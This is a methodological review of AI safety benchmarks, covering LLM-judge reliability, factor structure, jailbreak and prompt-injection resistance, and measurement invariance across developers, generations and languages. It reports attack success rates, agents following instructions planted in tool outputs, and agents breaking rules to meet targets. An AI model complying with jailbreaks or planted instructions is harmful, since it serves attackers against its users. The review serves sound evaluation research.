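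This design cannot show which judge is strictest, because each judge used different prompts. Zhang reports that GLM-5 found more harm (14.2%) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9%), but GLM-5 used all the prompts with the third wording, the strictest. Sonnet averaged 17.0% with those same prompts in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two.

How far judges agree depends on what they have to decide. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same replies to six judges. Of the English replies, 300 answered questions that called for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 answered requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

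α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 if the judges always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| Question for the judges (English replies) | α, advice and decisions | α, violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Judges can therefore recognise a refusal fairly reliably, but they share no common standard for safe financial advice. (The 0.40 is misleadingly low, since the judges agreed in 99.8% of comparisons. Almost none of those replies were refusals, which makes α unstable.)

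Low agreement between judges does not necessarily distort a factor structure. If five judges labeled every reply safe and a sixth labeled every reply unsafe, α would be −0.2, but replacing one judge with another would shift every model's score by the same amount. The advice replies may be a similar case, because Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe and the other judges did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used replies from only one model, GPT-4o mini, so we cannot tell from their data whether the judges would also rank models differently.

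A second test in the same study suggests a possible cause of that reordering. The team had each advice reply rewritten in ten styles, such as more formal, more hedged or shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety verdict in only 78% of comparisons between versions of a reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 85%, and the other four judges in about 98%. Models differ in style, so a judge that reacts to style will favour some of them on every benchmark it marks. But a hedged answer to a financial question may be safer than a confident one, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error.

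Judges may also make benchmarks look more alike than their publishers intended. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges follow the definition of safety in their instructions. Removing the definition hardly changed their accuracy. When the team changed it, for example by declaring all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe, the judges altered about 5% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, though they should have altered more than 15%.

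The judges could understand the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues presented the same rules as a choice between "class 1" and "class 2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. This is good evidence that judges rely on a standard they learned in training. If several benchmarks define harm differently but use the same judge, their scores may all partly reflect that judge's standard, which would raise the correlations between the scores. Nobody has measured the size of this effect on a safety suite.

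### Do the three factors follow the judges?

The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found line up closely with how the team scored each benchmark.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench (reversed) | language models, one of them fine-tuned for the task |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | string matching |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | a classifier and a similarity score |

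Sorting eight benchmarks at random into a group of four and two pairs would put the four with language-model judges together and the two with string matching together 1 time in 210. But publishers choose a judge to suit the test, and similar tests tend to get similar judges, so the data cannot show whether the factors come from the judges or from similarities between the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss the overlap between judges and factors. They mention imperfect judges in general, and suggest that lenient judging of some HarmBench items may give even unsafe models a minimum chance of passing.

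The contextual harm factor is the most doubtful. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it should group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it groups with the only other benchmark that uses string matching. String matching looks for set phrases such as "I cannot", so it can miss a refusal in unusual words, and it can count a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then complies. A model with either habit would get distorted scores on both benchmarks. The 0.65 correlation between contextual harm and refusal strictness also fits this account, since a single refusal trait measured by two methods would produce two correlated factors.

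A shared judge is a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.52 between Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, because they are scored by different methods, a classifier and a similarity score. Something else must produce the correlation, though it need not be truthfulness.

Shared judging also does not explain why OR-Bench loads negatively on refusal strictness. OR-Bench has strong negative correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If language-model judges simply favoured some models, those models would score higher on all four benchmarks, and OR-Bench would correlate positively with the other three. A judge could produce negative correlations only by mistaking some models' ordinary replies for refusals, which would raise their harm scores and lower their OR-Bench scores. Such mistakes are unlikely to be common enough to do this, because judges agree well about refusals of violent requests. Refusal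 strictness is therefore the factor least likely to come from the choice of judge.

### A design that would separate trait from method

A crossed design would score every trait with every method. Zhang calls for a design that crosses judge models with judge prompts, which would show how much of the variation comes from each. For a factor analysis, the design would also need several traits and many more models.

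The cheapest version needs no new replies. A team could take the saved replies to all eight benchmarks and mark each set with string matching, a classifier and two or three language models. It would need to adapt each judge to the question, since a tool that detects refusals cannot decide whether an answer is true. It could then fit a model in which each score depends on a trait and a method,

score = λ × trait + μ × method + noise,

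and compare it with a model that leaves out the method term. If AdvBench moved to the refusal factor once a language model marked it, contextual harm would be mostly a product of string matching. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC stayed together under every judge, the case for a separate trait would be much stronger.

Every method should also cover both harmful and harmless requests. A judge that favours a model will raise its scores on both, which increases the correlation between the two sets of scores. A strict model will do well on the harmful requests but badly on the harmless ones, which lowers the correlation.

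Testing the effect of answer format is harder, because models must answer the same questions again in a new form. A team could use one set of harmful requests in three ways, asking models to choose between two replies, say whether a reply is acceptable, and respond to the request themselves. But if choosing and responding were weakly correlated, the team could not tell from the statistics alone whether the cause was method variance or a real difference between knowledge and behaviour. It would have to decide beforehand which one it meant to measure.

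The number of models limits what any such design can detect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix of this kind to compare five personality factors written for AI systems with five human personality traits. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, yet none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4, as in the invented matrix, would take roughly 500 unrelated models for a single comparison. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks would reduce that number, so a crossed study should include several benchmarks for each trait and compare whole blocks of the matrix instead of single cells.

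## Is safety in ordinary use a different trait from safety under attack?

When safety means refusing to help with harm, safety in ordinary use and safety under attack are closely related and may be one trait. Resisting instructions that a third party has planted in an agent's data looks like a different trait, but the evidence for this is weaker because most of the studies that suggest it changed the kind of harm as well as the attack.

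In the default condition, a model receives its requests in plain words. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, describes this as use by a naive, non-adversarial user. Most of the requests are still hazardous, so these tests cover only a small part of ordinary use.

In the adversarial condition, the test adds something that could defeat the model's safeguards. It may disguise a harmful request (a jailbreak), hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads while doing a harmless job (a prompt injection), or put the agent under pressure, as PropensityBench does with deadlines and threats. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but a victim in an injection, so a model could easily resist one well and the other badly.

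### What each hypothesis predicts

If there is only one trait, an attack just makes an item harder. In the Rasch model, a plain request gets a safe reply with probability σ(θ − b), and the attacked version of the same request gets one with probability

σ(θ − b − δ),

where δ is the difficulty that the attack adds. Every model becomes less safe, and the order of the models stays the same.

The drops can still be very unequal in percentage points. With δ = 2, a model that is safe 99% of the time falls to 93%, while a model that is safe 80% of the time falls to 35%. A larger drop is therefore not evidence of a second trait.

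Scores near the ceiling cause a similar problem. If two models are safe 99% and 99.9% of the time, the first would give about three unsafe replies to 300 plain requests and the second would give none, a difference too small to tell them apart. Under a strong attack with δ = 5, they would be safe 40% and 87% of the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a spread of this sort in its estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The difference matters a great deal in practice, but a single trait could produce it if the four models differed slightly on plain requests.

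If there are two traits, each model has a separate θ for attacked requests, and the ranking of models changes under attack by more than noise can explain. The clearest sign would be an attack that makes some models less safe and others safer, because no single value of δ can produce both effects.

### Plain and disguised requests for harm

Joint analyses put plain and disguised requests on the same dimension. Using BenchMIRT, Ai2 found a safety axis that correlates at about 0.9 with HarmBench's plain requests and with each of three sets of jailbreak prompts. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.90 with the same axis must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other.

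The factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found don't separate ordinary use from attack either. AHB's stylised requests load on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, while AdvBench's blunt commands load on a different one.

The correlation of 0.72 in *Safety, or Just Capability?* is more informative because the two tests have little else in common. AgentHarm tests whether an agent with tools will carry out 44 harmful tasks. The other test puts 50 forbidden prompts into three published jailbreak templates and scores the written replies. To adjust for knowledge, the paper ranks the 19 models on each test, removes the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores predict, and correlates what remains.

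The result held up under several checks. With only one template, on which half of the models refused everything, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.67 when a refusal rate replaced AgentHarm's score, which counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. A general tendency to refuse probably does not explain the result, because AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with refusing XSTest's harmless prompts (about 0.01 across 17 models).

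Missing data are a bigger concern. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score. In the paper's test of every possible pair of values for them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but the 95% interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90 if both models had been very safe. The relation is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.24 with refusal rates on XSTest's harmful prompts, although neither test disguises its requests. The correlation is probably low because every model refused at least 83% of the XSTest prompts, which left little room for scores to differ. Adding an attack can therefore make a test more useful for measuring ordinary refusal, because it can separate models that score about the same on plain requests.

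### Agent benchmarks that rank models differently

The same paper also provides the best-known evidence for the opposite view. It ranks 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The table below shows the scores and ranks of four of these models. Higher scores are safer, and the R-Judge column shows specificity, a model's accuracy on the safe records.

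| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

Across all models available for each pair of benchmarks, R-Judge correlates at 0.30 with InjecAgent and 0.02 with AgentHarm, and InjecAgent correlates at −0.33 with AgentHarm. In the paper, random halves of each benchmark's items ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the choice of items does not explain the low correlations.

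However, some of the disagreement comes from model incompetence. Llama 3.1 8B may top the AgentHarm ranking partly because it fails at harmful tasks it attempts. On InjecAgent it gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and its score of 0.32 covers only those cases. Counting all the invalid outputs as safe would raise the score to 0.74, and counting them all as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12.

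*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares newer models on four benchmarks. Besides AgentHarm and InjecAgent, it uses AgentDojo, another test of planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. It measures agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate W, add up each model's ranks across the m benchmarks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With n models and no ties,

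W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if every model has the same total. It is also related to the average Spearman correlation r̄ between pairs of benchmarks:

W = (1 + (m − 1)r̄) / m.

Four unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.25, not 0. The reported W is 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. The paper concludes that the four benchmarks agree no better than random rankings would.

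That conclusion is fragile for two reasons. First, InjecAgent hardly separates the models. Of the 11 models with complete results, ten had no successful attacks and the other had one in 50. If tied models get their average rank, with the usual correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, which is still below the level expected by chance.

AgentDojo is the more serious problem. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed essentially all of its planted instructions but none of InjecAgent's, although the two benchmarks test the same kind of attack. The paper attributes the AgentDojo result to a real weakness in capable agents, which follow every instruction they find. It notes that models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's five settings, but they would also do so if the scores were reversed by mistake. Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise W to about 0.56,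 well above chance. There is no direct evidence that the scores are reversed, but the finding of no agreement depends on this one column.

### Attack, or kind of harm?

Even if the disagreement is real, it does not show that default and adversarial safety are different traits, because AgentHarm and InjecAgent differ in what the model must do as well as in whether there is an attack. In AgentHarm, the model must refuse its user, while in InjecAgent it must keep working for its user and ignore someone else's instructions. ODCV-Bench differs from both because nobody has to ask for anything harmful.

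*Safety, or Just Capability?* contains enough results to compare the two differences roughly:

| Tests compared | Attack? | Kind of harm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and jailbreak prompts | only in the second | same | 0.72 |
| InjecAgent and jailbreak prompts | in both | different | 0.21 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | only in the first | different | −0.33 |

(The first two correlations are adjusted for knowledge and the third is not.)

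The two tests with attacks agree less (0.21) than the two tests of harmful requests (0.72), only one of which has an attack. This suggests that the kind of harm matters more than the presence of an attack, since the two tests with attacks would be expected to agree well if resistance to attack were a broad trait. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interval around 0.21 runs from −0.36 to 0.67 and overlaps the interval around 0.72.

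### The same requests with and without attack

A cleaner test gives the same models the same requests twice, once plainly and once with an attack, and scores both sets of replies by the same rules. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark does this and reports a resilience gap for each model, which is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies to attacked ones.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested 39 open-weight text models with 1,200 plain prompts and jailbreak versions of the same prompts. The average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% on the plain prompts to 60.1% on the jailbreak versions. Goel and colleagues treat safety and jailbreak resistance as independent characteristics, arguing that a system can be strong in one but not the other.

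Their results are more consistent with a single trait than that description suggests. All 39 models became less safe under attack. On a five-grade scale, 29 fell by one grade, six fell by two and four kept their grade. The models' safety thus fell by largely similar amounts, although grades this broad could hide many changes in the models' ranking.

Goel and colleagues also propose a measure of independence. They take it as a sign that safety and resistance are separate if many replies change from safe to unsafe under attack and many others change from unsafe to safe. But random scoring errors produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in ten, independently each time. Even if a model always replied safely, with and without an attack, 9% of the pairs would appear to change in each direction.

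The next version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence for two traits. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.1% without attack to 18.7% under attack, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. The average increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, and the published averages imply that it was about zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) were safer under attack than without it.

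A gap near zero is compatible with safety being one trait, since a very safe model has little room to get worse. A clearly negative gap rules this out if the same attacks make other models less safe. But a gap of a point or two below zero could be chance, because with 264 plain prompts and an unsafe rate of 11%, the standard error is about two points before counting any error in the attacked score.

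Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons for the negative gaps. The model may fail to parse the transformed prompt, the judge may fail to parse an unusually formatted reply, or the model may detect the attack and refuse because of it. Only the last is plausibly a safety trait, and it makes the model less useful if the model also refuses harmless requests in the same format. Testing the model on harmless requests with the same transformations would show whether it does.

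The judge's errors are a particular worry. On a set of replies that people had labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It cannot have flagged safe replies at that rate across the whole benchmark, because the measured unsafe rate would then have been at least 37.9%, about twice what it was. Its false alarm rate must therefore be much lower on some replies than on others, and errors that vary in this way may not cancel when one condition's result is subtracted from the other's.

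The results by hazard show why attack and kind of harm need separate columns in any analysis:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

With plain prompts, the unsafe rate for sexual content was 13 times the rate for violent crimes. Under attack the two were almost equal. Maple and colleagues suggest that the requests models refuse most often leave an attack the most refusal to get past. That is reasonable, but a judge that wrongly flagged a similar share of attacked replies for every hazard would also even out the rates. (The lowest rate is just three unsafe replies out of 192.)

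These figures are averages over models, so they can't show whether the models' ranking changed. An attack could add more difficulty for violent crimes than for hate and still be consistent with a single trait, as long as the added difficulty in each category was the same for every model.

*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly controlled design for agents. The two versions in each of its 300 pairs have the same user instruction, starting state and grading rules, but only one contains planted material. This isolates the effect of the attack much better than comparing AgentHarm with InjecAgent does. Across 15 models running in the same agent software, attack success rates ranged from 10.1% to 94.4%. However, agents may rarely do anything prohibited when the task is harmless and there is no attacker. Their scores without an attack would then bunch near the maximum, making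 it hard to tell whether the models' ranking changes under attack.

### Is "under attack" one condition?

Attacks differ so much in their effects that resistance to them may be several traits. In the test by Goel and colleagues, all but one tactic made at least one model safer than plain prompts did, and all but one cut at least one model's share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points. In a smaller test of five models that accept images, one tactic worked every time on one model and never on another.

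In Cisco's tests of 15 models, attacks in a single message succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for all three Amazon Nova models. If conversational attacks were simply harder to resist, no model should have done better against them.

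In these results, a model's resistance also depends on how an operator sets it up. The success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, so the same model could rank very differently depending on that setting. An average over attack tactics hides these differences, and the average changes with the tactics the publisher includes.

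## Is the structure the same across developers, model generations and languages?

It is unclear whether safety benchmarks load on the same factors, and equally strongly, in every group of models and every language. Most studies have tested only whether individual items are harder for one group than for another. They find many such items across languages and a few between developers.

### Three levels of invariance

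A test has measurement invariance if models at the same position on the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, uses Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the trait and g is the group. This is a demanding condition, so researchers usually test weaker forms of it in steps. Write a benchmark score as

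score = ν + λθ + noise,

where λ is the loading and ν, the intercept, is the average score of models with θ = 0. A harder benchmark has a lower ν. The steps below follow *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of people's problematic use of generative AI that compared genders and nationalities.

| Level | What the groups share | What an analyst can then compare |
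|---|---|---|
| Configural | the same benchmarks belong to the same factors | which factors exist in each group |
| Metric | also the same loadings λ | how much models vary on a factor, and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | also the same intercepts ν | the groups' average positions on a factor |

Suppose two developers' models are equally safe, but a judge scores all of one developer's models five points higher because of their writing style. The intercepts then differ, so comparing the two developers' average scores is misleading. Comparisons between models from the same developer are still sound because the bias affects their scores equally. If the loadings differ as well, one point on the benchmark corresponds to a different amount of safety for each developer.

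Groups can also differ in how the factors correlate. Refusal strictness and truthfulness might be unrelated among one developer's models and correlate at 0.5 among another's. That would be a real difference in structure, even if the test measured both factors equally well in each group.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, where models of equal ability pass the item at different rates depending on their group. In this invented example, developers A and B each have 20 models, which the analyst divides into a weaker and a stronger band by overall ability.

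| | A, weaker | B, weaker | A, stronger | B, stronger | A, all | B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 passes | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Item 2 passes | 0 of 4 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Item 1 has no differential item functioning (DIF). Developer A's models pass it more often overall only because more of them are in the stronger band. Item 2 has DIF because Developer B's models pass it more often in each band, even though the overall pass rates are equal.

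The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. With n models in a band,

odds ratio = Σ(B passes × A fails / n) / Σ(B fails × A passes / n).

The ratio is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 for item 1 and 2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6 for item 2. At equal ability, B's models have 4.6 times the odds of passing item 2.

This method mainly detects uniform DIF, in which an item is harder for one group at every level of ability. DIF is non-uniform if the item's discrimination differs between groups, so that the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. Only non-uniform DIF indicates that the loadings differ.

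### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used this method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, in three ability bands. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest item statistic in each. They flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. As a check, they ran a logistic regression that used each model's estimated ability instead of bands.

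| Ability used to match the models | Items flagged, Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm topics | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags therefore disappear when the models are matched on their scores for the same type of item. This fits the earlier finding that HarmBench needs more than one dimension. If one developer's models are unusually good at not reciting copyrighted text, their copyright results raise their overall scores. Compared with other models with the same overall score, they will then seem to do too well on copyright items and too badly on the rest. Many items could be flagged this way even if none is unusual among items of its own type.

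Stewart and colleagues warn that finer matching can also absorb real differences between developers. The method estimates copyright ability from the same copyright items it tests. If a developer trained its models specifically not to recite protected text, their estimated copyright ability would rise along with their scores, so the difference from other developers would appear in the abilities and no item would stand out.

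The groups are also small, with eleven models split across three bands, so the method can detect only large differences. But models from one developer share training pipelines, which may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

A comparison of closed and open-weight models flagged no items under any of the three ways of matching, although the closed models averaged 0.776 and the open-weight models 0.507. Items can therefore work alike in both groups despite a large gap in average safety. But groups this far apart may have few models of similar ability to compare.

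Prompts also seem to have a similar order of difficulty across developers in the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues. They set aside one model family at a time and used how often the other four families had responded safely to a prompt in a given language to predict whether that family would too. A safe response got a higher prediction than an unsafe one 86% of the time. This does not test whether the loadings are equal across developers.

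### A harder language or a changed prompt?

If models respond less safely in Swahili than in English, Swahili may make every prompt harder to handle safely, or translation may have changed particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 1.9 million replies to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages. Their 61 model configurations came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. GPT-5.2 judged the replies, and the team modelled the probability of a safe one as

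P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the model's safety in English and δ is its gain or loss in the other language. The prompt's discrimination is α, and its difficulty in English is β. The other language adds difficulty γ to every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which is the DIF.

For example, if a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0 and a model has θ = 2 and δ = 0, the probability of a safe reply in English is 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.82 for this prompt and others with the same α and β. If translation also gives this prompt a τ of 2, its probability alone falls further, to 0.38.

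Estimating γ and τ separately requires a further assumption, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves all predictions unchanged. The usual solution is to find anchors, which are items that work the same way in every group. A standard procedure that repeatedly discards items with DIF left no anchors. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the 40 prompts with the least evidence of DIF and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls most other τ values towards zero but allows a few large ones.

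They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data in which half the prompts had DIF. When equal numbers of prompts became harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the affected prompts became harder, 60% of the anchors had DIF, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The method is therefore reasonable when translation makes some prompts harder and others easier. If translation mostly makes prompts harder, researchers using the method could wrongly conclude that the whole language is harder when only some of the prompts have changed.

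### What the multilingual study found

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although people commonly expect safety to be worst in languages with little training data. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension does not explain the gap, because only about 2% of the Grok replies in the four languages audited showed that the model had not understood the prompt, and correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

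On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most often in English, but eight GPT configurations replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. The reversal therefore occurs on both datasets, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

The changes to individual prompts were sometimes very large. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car said "warm a car" instead, and its τ was 8.2. That item no longer measures how readily a model refuses to help with car theft. Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ, so mistranslation is not the main cause overall. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

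The list of changed prompts also depends on the reference language. The hot-wiring question had a τ of at least 5 in seven languages, including Italian and Korean, so the English version may be the unusual one. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. On average, two lists of the 100 most affected prompts shared about 55 prompts. The ranking of models was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88.

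The full model ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 94% of the time when predicting randomly held-out responses, compared with 89% without τ. When the team held out a whole language, the figure was still 88%. Prompts therefore mostly keep their order of difficulty when translated, and DIF matters most for a minority of them. The team called safety unidimensional based on a factor analysis, but they report one eigenvalue ratio for the whole dataset rather than one per language, so the analysis does not show that the structure is the same in every language.

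### Does knowledge of the language explain the differences?

*XL-SafetyBench* gives some evidence that models are not less safe in some languages simply because they know them less well. The correlation between knowledge and attack success shrank from −0.47 to −0.03 when the paper removed model and language averages. The paper also fitted a regression on attack success with a separate level for each model and a term for knowledge. Adding the languages explained another 3.4 percentage points of the variance, a small but statistically significant gain.

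These language differences could be differences between countries or prompts. The benchmark pairs each language with one country and uses prompts based on local institutions, such as South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time on the American prompts and 57.0% on those for the United Arab Emirates. Since the prompts are not translations of one another, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from harder prompts.

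The paper also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and their replies marked safe were often irrelevant or incoherent rather than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had an attack success rate of only 8.0%, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Seven of these local models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of the seven gave more such replies than proper refusals. The ten frontier models almost never gave such replies. Comparing the two groups' average attack success rates is therefore misleading, because the rate mostly measures refusal in the frontier models but partly measures incompetence in the local ones.

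### Judges are less reliable in some languages

An item can also seem easier or harder in another language because the judge model makes different mistakes there. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government AI safety bodies tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge model's verdicts on more than 5% of replies in each of six languages, including Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%).

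In the most common error, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. Such errors make a language look safer than it is. They are also as large as the differences between languages, since human verdicts put every language within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The human standard may also vary, because different institutes annotated different languages and most had few annotators.

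Judge error seems to explain little of the DIF that Zhang and colleagues found. They compared three judges on 9,450 replies, and the size of τ correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with disagreement between the judges. But the judges disagreed 17.7% of the time on the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language, versus 9.8% for the rest. The comparison also cannot detect mistakes that all three judges share.

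The joint exercise gives weak evidence that the pattern across named dimensions also varies by language. Jailbreak protection was generally weaker outside English, but for privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. The exercise tested only two models, so it cannot show how these dimensions correlate in each language.

### A comparison from capability tests

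Capability tests show the same problem on a large scale. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted a separate IRT model to each language version of two benchmarks. They used 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on seven language versions of Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
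|---|---|---|
| Items with significant DIF relative to English, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Range of DIF rates across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |

A mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, so this much DIF suggests that translated safety prompts, which depend more on culture, are very unlikely to be free of it. But the figures do not directly measure DIF in safety prompts, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

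The ranking of models can stay largely the same even when many items show DIF. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items using results in one language and used them to rank models in another. These rankings typically correlated with those from the full benchmark at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Both figures are for the Rasch model, tested on language models that they had not used to select the items. Items that become harder and items that become easier can partly cancel out in a total score.

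Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. The average correlation between two languages on MGSM was about 0.50 for item difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimates agreed well when the team split the language models into halves within one language. The team could not run a formal DIF test on discrimination because they found no set of items stable enough to serve as anchors. If safety benchmarks behave similarly, metric invariance across languages will be harder to establish than a similar order of item difficulty.

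### Model generations

There is less evidence on model generations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the main findings held in models from both before and after October 2024. This comparison is closest to a test of configural invariance and cannot show that the loadings are equal. The two groups had only 27 and 26 models, so even if all the models were independent, a correlation of 0.5 in the older models would have to drop to about zero in the newer ones for the difference to be statistically significant.

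Some relationships may well have changed. For example, HarmBench's correlation with capability was weakly negative in Ren and colleagues' 2024 panel but positive in Ai2's later panel.

Saturation limits what we can learn from splitting models by date. At a pass rate of 0.93, typical of the three saturated HELM Safety datasets, each item has about two failures in a group of 27 models, which is too few to estimate the item's discrimination.

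Saturation can also make the structure appear to change when it has not. Suppose two benchmarks each load at 0.8 on one factor, so they correlate at 0.64. If the factor's standard deviation halves in the next generation of models while the unstandardized loadings and noise variance stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.31. An analyst who compared only the two correlation matrices might conclude that the benchmarks had begun to measure different things.

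### Have researchers compared the factors themselves?

A multi-group factor analysis would fit the same factors in each group, then force the loadings and finally the intercepts to be equal across groups, checking at each step whether the fit gets worse. A non-exhaustive search found no such analysis of safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues pooled models from all developers in their factor analysis, so their three factors describe the panel as a whole and may not hold within any one developer's models.

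Zhang and colleagues' model gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, so it assumes equal loadings instead of testing them. One of their side checks, a logistic regression, counts against this assumption. It flagged the average prompt outside the anchor set for non-uniform DIF (discrimination that differs between languages) in 5.6 of the nine other languages, and even the average anchor prompt in 3.0. These counts may be too high because the 61 configurations are variants of only 16 base models.

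*XL-SafetyBench* measures how often jailbreaks succeed and how often models notice a cultural problem hidden in an innocent request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. Across ten frontier models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.74, so models that resisted attacks better also tended to notice more of the cultural problems. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was only −0.27. But with seven models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.85 to 0.6, and the three open-weight models span almost the full range of attack success, so removing them would weaken the correlation even if the structure were the same.

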